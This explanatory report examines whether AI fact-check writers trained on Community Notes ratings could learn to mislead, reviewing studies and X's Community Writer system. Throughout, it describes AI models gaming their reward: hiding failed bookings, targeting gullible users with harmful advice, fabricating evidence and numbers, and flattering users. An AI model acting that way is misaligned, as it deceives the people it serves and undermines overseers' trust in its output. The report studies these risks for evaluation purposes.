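Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward these replies, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward them. It does show how easily the chatbot learned to give the rewarded replies, even though nobody told it to lie and its earlier safety training discouraged lying.

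The booking setting has the clearest parallel with fact checks, because the rater approves of a false statement when the rater can't see the evidence against it. Contributors to Community Notes see a note and its link, but not the searches the writer ran. A note writer that found contrary evidence could therefore leave it out without being rated lower.

### Can a note writer target gullible raters?

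In a further test of therapy talk, only some of the users rewarded harmful support. The chatbot received a short profile of each user. These users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others implied independence. Even when gullible users made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while treating nearly everyone else properly.

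The chatbot could target gullible users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of gullible and other users, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference between the profiles, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red. When the opening messages were identical, it could still tell users apart from the rest of the conversation, though less reliably, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

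This strategy depends on writing a different reply for each user. A Community Note has one text for everyone, and its writer does not know who will rate it. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model with no information about individual paid annotators can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

A small gullible group is even less useful when a note needs agreement across viewpoints. In the flooded-airport example, a note with 20 ratings needed about 78% approval in each camp. If 2% of raters approved of everything, 77.6% of the others would still have to approve.

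But a note writer could learn to target posts instead of people. It has access to a post's topic and language, which influence who rates the note and what those raters already believe. Suppose both political camps share a misconception about 2% of posts. A writer trained on ratings could learn to repeat the misconception on those posts and stay accurate on the rest. If accurate notes pass 20% of the time and these misleading ones pass 50% of the time, then out of 1,000 proposed notes, 196 accurate ones and 10 misleading ones would be displayed. About 5% of displayed notes would be misleading, although 98% of proposed notes were accurate. The favourite-colour result suggests that the writer could learn to do this without being told which posts these were, as long as something about them predicted the ratings.

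Ordinary tests could easily miss such a narrow fault. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, and the chatbot that had learned to mislead 2% of its users scored no worse than before training.

A minority of raters can also affect what a model tells everyone. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on its conversations with simulated users and found it became less honest under pressure when only 10% of the users were biased. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread incorrect information. Attackers doing this through Community Notes ratings would also have to build rating histories that placed them in both camps.

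### What safety training and filtering fixed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added standard safety data, which contains examples of harmless and harmful replies, to the chatbot's training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

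The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot was trained on them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case.

In therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. In booking help, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often let these conversations through, although its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception.

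A filter that compared each sentence of a note with its source could likewise push the writer towards paltering.

### A simulated audience for news posts

The social media task in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is closer to note writing, because the model turns a news article into a short public post. The model was told to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". In two other tasks, it wrote sales pitches from product descriptions and campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and was again told to stay true to the source.

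El and Zou trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote two posts for each article. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different biographies and picked the post each reader would prefer. Some biographies were of film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate whichever of two posts most readers preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught the model to predict what the readers thought of the two posts. El and Zou used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

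The paper reports that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split when the trained model competes with the untrained one. The rises in deception and disinformation are relative increases from low starting rates.

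| Task | Wins against the untrained model | Deception or disinformation before | Deception or disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | 54.9% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Only the social media figures all describe the same trained model. The paired sales figures come from models trained with different methods, and the paired election figures also come from different models. The model that won 56.3% of sales had a relative rise in deceptive marketing of only 5.7%, while the model that won 54.9% of votes had a 26.2% rise in disinformation, slightly above the headline figure.

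The rise of 188.6% means that about 49 of the 1,024 test posts contained disinformation after training, up from 17 before. To detect disinformation, El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether a post contained numbers or other quantitative claims that did not appear in the article. This check misses false statements without numbers and counts a true number from another source as disinformation. It agreed with human judgement on 18 of 20 sample posts.

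El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The table shows, for both audiences, the share of social media posts with unsupported numbers.

| Model | Audience | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
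| Qwen3 8B | Demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

All eight trained versions got more likes than their untrained models, but unsupported numbers became more common in only three and less common in five. On average, the rate rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because the untrained models' rates differ by one to two points between the audiences even though those models had no contact with either. The rise from 1.66% to 4.79% is probably too large to be due to chance.

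The other measures were more consistent. With the biographical audience, El and Zou found increases in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, and the exception was unsupported numbers in Llama's posts. The study therefore shows that training on audience approval can make a model less faithful to its source even when it is instructed to stay faithful, although the study's most quoted figure is its most extreme.

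One example suggests how the unsupported numbers may arise. An article about a bombing reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, one trained version gave the correct figure, and the other gave 80. If readers prefer specific posts, training may lead models to include more numbers, some of which will be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in political persuasion, where models that made more claims also made more errors.

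### How well do simulated audiences represent people?

The readers in El and Zou's experiment saw only the two posts and could not compare them with the article, so an invented number looked as good as a real one. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, as note contributors can.

Thirty-eight people compared sales pitches from one of the trained Llama models with pitches from the untrained model. They chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the 55.9% that the simulated customers had predicted, so the gain in approval carried over to people. But the test did not separate misleading pitches from honest ones, so it provides little evidence about whether people rewarded the misleading parts. El and Zou did not repeat the test for social media posts.

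Simulated and real audiences may also reward different kinds of writing. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared real answers on an online platform with answers that language models wrote to attract different levels of engagement. To attract more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning, whereas real engagement was more strongly associated with emotional and expressive language. If simulated readers also rate text with extra claims more highly, they will push a writer towards more numbers than real readers would.

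This objection is weaker for the proposal by Li and colleagues, because their note writer would also learn from simulated ratings. Their reward model should still be more realistic than a chatbot playing Dorothy, because it would be trained on real Community Notes ratings.

Engagement also differs from helpfulness. People may like a post because it amuses or angers them, whereas a contributor has to decide whether a note helps readers understand a post. Some of the tricks that worked in these experiments would fail under the bridging algorithm. In the elections task, populist language rose from 26.7% to 30.0% of Qwen's speeches after rejection fine-tuning, and one trained speech attacked the "radical progressive left". Such wording would lose a note support from one political camp, but a wrong death toll would not put off either camp for political reasons.

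### Inventing evidence for a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, made fabrication easier to detect by giving the model a fixed list of evidence. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. Its reward came almost entirely from the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

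The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps. Before training, the smaller model moved a sceptical juror, who began at 10%, up by an average of 49 points, and the larger one by 37. After training, both averaged 86. The number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two settings they had not been trained on, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

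False information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, even after Wei and colleagues adjusted for the strength of each case. Honest tactics such as logical argument also worked, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, false claims persuaded people no better than true ones, so the simulated juror may have been easier to fool than real people.

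Wei and colleagues also asked the prosecutor models to judge whether fabricated claims were true, and the models more easily identified claims from later in training as false. Helpfulness hacking would require errors that are harder to spot. But training also made the models worse at recognising fabrications, including their own, so some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than lies.

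Wei and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage. Describing honest and dishonest tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalising each dishonest tactic in the reward cut the number of these tactics by more than half, and the models' persuasiveness then rose by only 26–27%. Training the models to recognise fabrications gave them nearly perfect accuracy on that task but hardly changed how often they used dishonest tactics. A note writer that can check its sources may likewise fail to do so if its reward depends only on ratings.

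Other results are mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that bargaining agents based on Qwen3 8B became less honest when they trained only on their own profits, with no reward for deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning moved a model's deception rate by only about two points, whether the reward favoured business results or honesty, and the change was not statistically clear. A run this short does not rule out a larger effect with more training.

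### Feedback from real users

Two companies have described training large chatbots on the reactions of real users. Users of Meta's chatbot attach a heart emoji to about 0.1% of its replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

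| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in every reply, and its tone became more cheerful. In the earlier model, these changes would count as polish.

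Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, although users often gave hearts to answers they thought were correct. Optimising on its scores would therefore do little to keep replies accurate. However, the hearts came mostly from conversations about relationships, role-play and companionship, where accuracy matters less than in a fact check.

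The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

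The OpenAI case shows that training on approval can cause problems in a leading model with real users, so the results above are not simply due to small models or simulated raters. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not measure the effect of the thumbs ratings separately. The model also mainly flattered and gave bad advice to the people rating it, rather than making false claims that misled independent readers.

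How the update passed OpenAI's checks may be more relevant to note writers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the company gave those results more weight than the testers' doubts. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had become sycophantic. A count of Helpful notes has the same weakness because it also measures approval.

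## How far are AI note writers already optimised on ratings?

X already uses a count of Helpful notes to decide how many notes each AI writer may submit. Writers whose notes do well with raters can submit more and choose from more posts. X's own system, the Community Writer, also uses past or predicted ratings to choose posts, train one of its language models, filter drafts and withdraw notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, describe the rules and the system as of June 2026.

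### Ratings set the quota

Predicted ratings matter even before a writer is admitted. X trained ClaimOpinion, the classifier in the admission test, on the tags and statuses of past notes. At least 30% of a new writer's 50 test notes must score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. These thresholds are low. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, only five failed on ClaimOpinion, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and 32 published notes.

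After admission, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all counted notes

Suppose a writer has 100 counted notes, of which 20 are Helpful, four are Not Helpful and 76 have no verdict. Its hit rate is (20 − 4) / 100, or 16%. For hit rates between 15% and 20%, the rule is

daily quota = 200 + 6,000 × (hit rate − 0.15)

so this writer may submit 260 notes a day. The quota rises slowly at first and then steeply, from 15 notes a day at a hit rate of 5% to 50 at 10%, 200 at 15% and the maximum of 500 at 20%.

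X calculates the hit rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure excludes notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, which reduces the penalty for writing about posts that few people see. A writer also cannot exceed five times its average daily output over the past 30 days. If at least three of its last five notes with a verdict were Not Helpful, its quota drops to five notes a day.

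Among human notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful, which gives a hit rate (the difference between the two) of 1.4%. Under these rules, an AI writer with that record could submit only five notes a day.

The hit rate also controls which posts a writer can see. Every admitted writer can use the smallest feed, which carries about 430 posts a day. The larger feeds require a hit rate of at least 5%, with no more than 10% of notes Not Helpful. The largest feed, which carries about 24,400 posts a day, also requires at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes over the past 90 days.

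None of these rules measures accuracy directly. A developer who wants a larger quota needs better verdicts, and can get them by writing better notes or by avoiding difficult posts.

### Inside the Community Writer

The Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers and has to earn its quota as they do. The table lists its main components and the purpose of each.

| Component | What it decides | Target or test |
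|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Which posts to write about | Whether the post is likely to receive a Helpful note |
| CN Grok | What to research and write | What people found helpful in the past |
| Grok 4.20 | What to research and write | Written instructions |
| ClaimOpinion | Which of up to three drafts to keep from each model | Predicted tags and status |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Whether a draft goes further | Predicted status |
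| Recent Context Rejector | Whether a draft goes further | Resemblance to recent failures |
| Screenshot Rejector | Whether a draft on a post with images or video goes further | Whether the source shows what the note claims |
| Deletion Model | Whether to withdraw a published proposal | Actual ratings so far |

The Notable Post Model was trained on posts that did or did not receive a Helpful note from any writer. It uses the post's text, reactions to the post and the post author's history with Community Notes.

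In June 2026, the model let through 17.1% of the posts in the largest feed. The full feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote Helpful notes, and the filtered feed included 55.8%, so the model discarded about a quarter of such posts in the feed. It has probably also learned to discard false posts that divide the two political camps, because notes on them rarely become Helpful. Miller and colleagues do not report which topics it discards.

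### A model trained on ratings beside one that is not

X made CN Grok by training Grok further on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgement and presentation. According to Miller and colleagues, this training used "inputs about what people previously found helpful", so its aim resembles that of RLCF, the proposal to train note writers on community ratings.

Miller and colleagues do not explain how X turned past ratings into a training signal or how hard it optimised, so it is unclear how closely the method resembles RLCF. The method matters because imitation and selection had opposite effects on accuracy in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

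Grok 4.20, the other writer, has had no special training for notes and relies on a longer prompt. Its instructions are to judge whether the post is misleading and whether readers would value a correction, and then to write notes that are "convincing, concise, objective, and well sourced". Both models can search the web and X, open pages, examine images and video, and decline to write a note. On the largest feed, they produced no draft for about a third of the posts they received.

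If drafts from both models pass all the filters, the system submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it may submit Grok 4.20's as well. These pairs are close to what a test for helpfulness hacking would need, because they contain notes on the same post from a model trained on ratings and a model that was not. Fact-checkers could judge the notes without knowing which model wrote them. The test would not perfectly isolate the effect of the training, because the models also have different prompts and both sets of notes have already passed filters based on predicted ratings. Miller and colleagues do not report how the two models' notes compare in accuracy or in ratings.

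### Filters for approval and for substance

The Helpfulness Rejector is another Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data, in this case to predict whether a note will become Helpful. It can open a note's sources, so it may well catch factual errors. But even a perfect predictor of Helpful status would pass notes with errors that contributors usually accept.

The Recent Context Rejector compares each draft with 100 recent Helpful notes and 100 recent notes that were Not Helpful or withdrawn. It blocks a draft that repeats a specific pattern from the second group. Here too, past ratings determine which notes count as failures.

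The Screenshot Rejector is the clearest check on a note's substance. It receives images of the post and of every page the note cites. If a note claims that a photograph is old or from somewhere else, the cited page must show exactly the same photograph. In the flooded-airport example, a link to a report on a different flood would fail this test. A link to the right photograph would pass even if the note gave the wrong date, although the model might still detect the mismatch.

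This check applies only to posts with images or video. For text-only posts, the system has no separate step that compares the finished note with its source.

Together, the filters discard most drafts. On the largest feed in June, the models drafted notes for 76,787 posts, but the system submitted notes on 8,981 of them (11.7%). About a tenth of those posts ended up with a Helpful note from the system.

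If the submitted notes were the top 11.7% of drafts on a single score, the selection would be about as strict as choosing the best of 13 random drafts. In the earlier model, with a correlation of 0.5 between score and accuracy, the submitted notes would be about 0.8 standard deviations more accurate than the average draft and 1.5 standard deviations more polished. The real filters combine several tests, so this is only a rough estimate of the pressure they apply.

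### Withdrawing notes before the verdict

After a note is submitted, the Deletion Model checks its ratings and tags every minute, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and estimates whether the note will become Helpful. It can withdraw a note after three or four ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note won't become Helpful, and a lower confidence threshold applies from the fifth rating. In practice, a note needs about five ratings to become Not Helpful, so the system can often withdraw it before that happens.

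A withdrawn note stays in the total used for the hit rate but no longer counts as Not Helpful, so a writer can raise its hit rate by withdrawing bad notes without improving the rest. If the earlier writer, with 20 Helpful and four Not Helpful notes among 100, had withdrawn two of the four in time, its hit rate would have been 18% instead of 16%, and its quota 380 notes instead of 260. Withdrawing all four would have given it a hit rate of 20% and the full quota of 500.

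Early withdrawal saves volunteers' time and removes many bad notes quickly. But it can remove an accurate note because of three or four unfavourable ratings, before other contributors can disagree.

Withdrawals also affect comparisons between writers. If only notes with a verdict are counted, a writer can raise its score by withdrawing notes that are about to be rated Not Helpful. Miller and colleagues allow for this by counting withdrawn and Not Helpful notes together as "low quality". R Street Institute counts only notes with a verdict in reporting that 88.8% of AI notes were Helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 68.5% of human notes.

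If ratings have not made a note Helpful after one hour, the Community Writer drafts another and submits it if it differs enough from the original. It does the same if the note is still not Helpful after three hours. Ratings also shape X's Collaborative Notes, which launched in February 2026. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Grok drafts a note on request and revises it as ratings and suggestions arrive, with the aim of making it "as helpful as possible". The June figures exclude Collaborative Notes.

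### What the June figures measure

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, and received 22% of contributors' ratings. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as everyone else's to become Helpful, and received about 40% as many ratings each, partly because weak notes were withdrawn early. Its Helpful notes also received 55% of all views of Helpful notes, partly because it works quickly. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

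These figures are weak evidence about the effect of training on ratings. Among notes with a verdict or enough ratings to get one, the Community Writer had a higher share of Helpful notes than other AI writers, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). The other AI writers took about 95% of their posts from the two smallest feeds, where Helpful notes are more common, so the comparison may understate the Community Writer's advantage. Any advantage could come from its choice of posts, its filters or its training.

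Miller and colleagues measure status, speed, reach and the use of ratings, but not accuracy. Their appendices cover the quota formula and the number of ratings that notes receive. The one accuracy figure they cite, for notes on COVID-19 and vaccines, comes from a study published in 2024, before AI writers joined. They report separate test results for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model but not for the Screenshot Rejector, the main check on substance, so it is unclear how many factual errors it catches.

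X has released the system's code and prompts, so outsiders can examine these choices. There is no independent judgement of whether the notes are true.

### Writers that rely on prompts

Several independent AI note writers use general-purpose models that their developers have not trained on ratings. X's terms prohibit developers from using its interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model, so most outside developers have to rely on instructions and filters.

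*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes an AI note writer built for a field test. One model, Grok-4-fast, gathers evidence from the web and X, and another, GPT-5-mini, decides whether to write a note and drafts it. The system declined to write notes on 29.0% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and on 6.9% because it lacked evidence.

Ratings still influence this writer indirectly. Li and Bakker told it to look for sources from across the political spectrum so that both sides would be more likely to accept its notes, and they filtered its drafts with ClaimOpinion. Any developer can filter drafts this way, because X's *Community Notes* documentation describes a function that returns a draft's ClaimOpinion score before submission. They could also use the score to choose the best of several drafts (best-of-N selection).

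*World's First AI Community Note*, by Young, describes an early AI writer that puts more weight on sources. Claude Sonnet 4 drafts a note from search results, then the system opens the cited page and checks that its text supports the note. Unlike the Screenshot Rejector, this check applies to posts with or without images. Young added the check because language models often invent web addresses. After seeing only a few search results, the writer also tended to claim that something had not happened, so the prompt tells it not to mention a lack of evidence unless the source does.

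Mahadevan, in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, describes an AI note writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation. It covers only US politics. It discards any draft in which the model has written a web address itself, and adds only links that a search has returned. If the evidence does not address the exact claim in a post, it writes nothing. Mahadevan expects it to have a low helpfulness rating, partly because of its narrow subject. Under X's rules, a low hit rate would also mean a small quota, however accurate its notes were.

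AI note writers cannot always access the sources they need. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Election officials may also answer a rumour on Facebook, where people can read the reply but her bot cannot. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. DiResta approves every note before submission, which would be hard to do for a bot that submits hundreds of notes a day.

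### A few operators, with people as the final judges

AI note writing was concentrated in a few accounts from the start. In November 2025, Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* counted 174 Helpful notes from the leading AI account and 105 from the leading human. According to R Street Institute, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of Helpful ones over the seven months to March 2026. Indicator later reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

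DiResta reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system, so most AI-written fact checks on X come from one developer's models and filters. The Community Writer also uses several accounts, so there are fewer developers than accounts. Indicator, by contrast, described the people behind the AI accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. If X's training signal favoured a particular kind of error, that error could appear across half of all displayed notes. X's future training data would also contain more and more ratings of its own notes.

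The R Street Institute warns that a few high-volume operators could game the system or introduce a consistent slant, although the bridging algorithm offers some protection.

X says that AI has changed only how people and machines write notes, and that "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X". This is true of the final decision, because the Community Writer's filters can keep a note from raters but cannot give it Helpful status. X also treats raters' approval as evidence of quality. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of them on the platform.

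On 42% of the posts with a Helpful note in June, only AI writers had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues conclude that human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post or lacked the time to research it.

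## Do ratings pick out accurate notes in practice?

X and most developers of AI note writers judge a note by whether it becomes Helpful. Checking whether Helpful notes are also accurate requires evidence other than ratings. Researchers have done this for health notes written before AI writers joined Community Notes, but the main studies of AI notes have measured only what raters thought of them.

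### Why a crowd can be harder to fool than one person

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply records one user's view, whereas a note's helpfulness score combines the views of many people with different politics, all of whom can open the note's link. X also runs checks, separate from the bridging algorithm's main formula, that use the tags contributors attach to notes.

Having many raters helps most if they make mistakes independently. In the flooded-airport example, a note needed about 16 Helpful ratings out of 20, or 64 out of 100. The table shows how often a false note would reach those numbers if the two camps were equally large and every rater had the same, independent chance of rating it Helpful.

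| Chance that each rater approves the false note | Displayed with 20 ratings | Displayed with 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03% | Less than 0.001% |
| 65% | 12% | 62% |

If raters approve false notes 40% of the time, almost none pass. The second row uses roughly the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers from one of Wen and colleagues' trained models. At that rate, many false notes pass, and extra ratings make them more likely to pass because the share of approvals a note needs falls as ratings accumulate.

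Real raters also share blind spots. Suppose that 40% of false notes repeat something nearly everyone believes, and the other 60% fool nobody. The average rater again approves 40% of false notes, but now about 40% of those notes are displayed, however many people rate them.

Lack of time can produce the same kind of shared error. R Street Institute assumes that a contributor spends 1.5 minutes on each rating, including reading the post and evaluating the note's sources. This assumed time is half of what Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators for each answer about a long passage.

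Coordinated manipulation is a different risk because it changes who seems to approve of a note without making the note more convincing. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) described bridging as fairly robust to strategic rating, but added that the small group of early contributors might explain this. In *Gaming Consensus*, a joint Stanford University and X study, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated accounts that pose as people with opposing views. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for Helpful. They could not rescue any notes that scored low enough to be Not Helpful, so the risk mainly concerns borderline notes.

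The simulation covered only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and it requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. In response to the study, X added a check that uses ratings from contributors it asks to rate a note. If their ratings produce a score too far from the overall one, X does not display the note. A group would need far more accounts to get round this check, because its members could no longer choose which notes to rate.

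Hiding a good note seems easier than promoting a bad one. Laprevotte estimates that under X's existing rules, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could promote only 4.0%. These safeguards do not stop false notes that contributors believe.

### Vaccine notes before AI writers

The best-known check of accuracy, which Allen and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, had an encouraging result. They collected 657 notes on COVID-19 vaccination from December 2022 to December 2023, and reviewers with expertise in infectious disease and virology judged a random sample. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* summarises the study.

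The reviewers found 97.5% of the sampled notes entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. They classed the other 2% as partially accurate because these notes addressed conclusions that scientists still debate. Of the sampled notes, 49% cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets, and 7% cited blogs, tabloids or similar sources.

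According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the reviewers agreed on the accuracy of 96% of the 205 notes in the sample before they discussed their differences. The 0.5% is therefore a single note, and sampling error alone would allow for a true rate of inaccurate notes of up to about 2.7%.

These figures show that the notes were accurate, but not that raters favoured accurate notes, because the published figures include no comparison with rejected ones. If raters had rejected other vaccine notes that were just as accurate, their choices would not have improved accuracy. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) treats the study as evidence about notes that had become Helpful.

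Vaccines are also relatively easy to fact-check, because there are plenty of authoritative sources. Nimit Desai, a co-author of the study, said that the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation". The result may not carry over to breaking news or to subjects on which experts disagree. People wrote all the notes, so the study did not cover notes written by language models.

### True notes with sources that do not support them

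Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, compared accepted (Helpful) notes with rejected (Not Helpful) ones. They collected 30,791 English-language health notes written up to August 2025 and found 634 Not Helpful notes whose links all still worked. They then picked 634 Helpful notes at random.

GPT-4.1 graded each note in two steps. It first judged whether the cited sources were relevant to the post's claim. If they were, it then judged whether the note represented them without errors, exaggeration or misleading framing.

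| GPT-4.1's verdict | Helpful notes | Not Helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sources relevant and correctly represented | 477 (75.2%) | 281 (44.3%) |
| Sources relevant but misrepresented | 89 (14.0%) | 172 (27.1%) |
| Sources not relevant | 68 (10.7%) | 181 (28.5%) |

Raters clearly favoured well-supported notes. If status and support each reflect an underlying quantity that follows a bell curve, the figures in the table imply a correlation of about 0.48 between those quantities. That is close to the 0.5 assumed in the earlier model of accuracy and polish, where selection improved accuracy but improved polish more. The estimate is rough because the sample leaves out notes without a verdict and the grader makes mistakes.

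A quarter of Helpful notes failed GPT-4.1's check, but they were not necessarily false. One responded to a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note linked to an Association page on heart disease that did not mention vaccines. A note can correctly deny such a claim even if its link does not support it. The vaccine study and this one can therefore both be right, because the reviewers of vaccine notes judged accuracy and source quality separately, whereas GPT-4.1 judged whether the sources backed the notes.

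Wu and colleagues conclude that raters "often reward stylistic fluency over factual rigor". Their main analysis does not support this, because they did not measure how fluent the notes were. Some raters may have known that the post was false and approved the note without opening its link. That would not be a preference for style, but it would still be a weakness, because the same habit would lead raters to approve a false note with an irrelevant link.

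Two experts examined the 89 Helpful notes that GPT-4.1 had faulted for misrepresenting relevant sources. The main problems they found were claims that the sources did not support, misread sources and overgeneralisation. Their task was to explain the failures, and Wu and colleagues describe no similar review of the notes that passed. GPT-4.1 may therefore have missed errors that a person would also miss.

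Two prediction models give a better idea of how much a rating depends on wording. Wu and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether a health note was rated Helpful or Not Helpful from the post and the note's text, with the links removed. It was right for 81% of 1,000 notes it had not been trained on. Selvam and colleagues predicted notes' helpfulness scores with moderate accuracy from the notes' text alone.

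These results show that a reward model can learn to predict ratings fairly well without learning to check a source. Raters may still take accuracy into account, since accurate notes may read differently from inaccurate ones, for instance because they give specific facts.

The same study also gives a reason to want AI writers. Wu and colleagues had 15 language models write new notes using the sources that people had cited. On posts with a Helpful human note, GPT-4.1's notes passed both checks 87.9% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the human notes. On posts with a Not Helpful note, the figures were 69.6% and 44.3%. GPT-4.1 graded its own notes, but it gave those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 similar marks. Some smaller models did worse than people, including Ministral 8B, whose notes passed 56.9% of the time on posts with a Helpful human note.

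Wu and colleagues did not optimise these writers on Community Notes ratings or submit their notes to X. The results suggest that a capable model represents its sources well when it has not been trained to win votes, which makes it a useful baseline for judging a model that has.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

From November 2025 to January 2026, real contributors in Li and Bakker's field test rated notes by an AI writer that relied on prompts and filters. The AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. The analysis used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

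A smaller share of AI notes than human notes reached Helpful status (13.1% versus 18.0%), but a smaller share also reached Not Helpful (1.1% versus 4.1%). Timing probably explains much of these differences, because AI writers have to wait until enough readers have flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one. AI notes received fewer ratings (a median of 22, versus 51 for human notes), and the bridging algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

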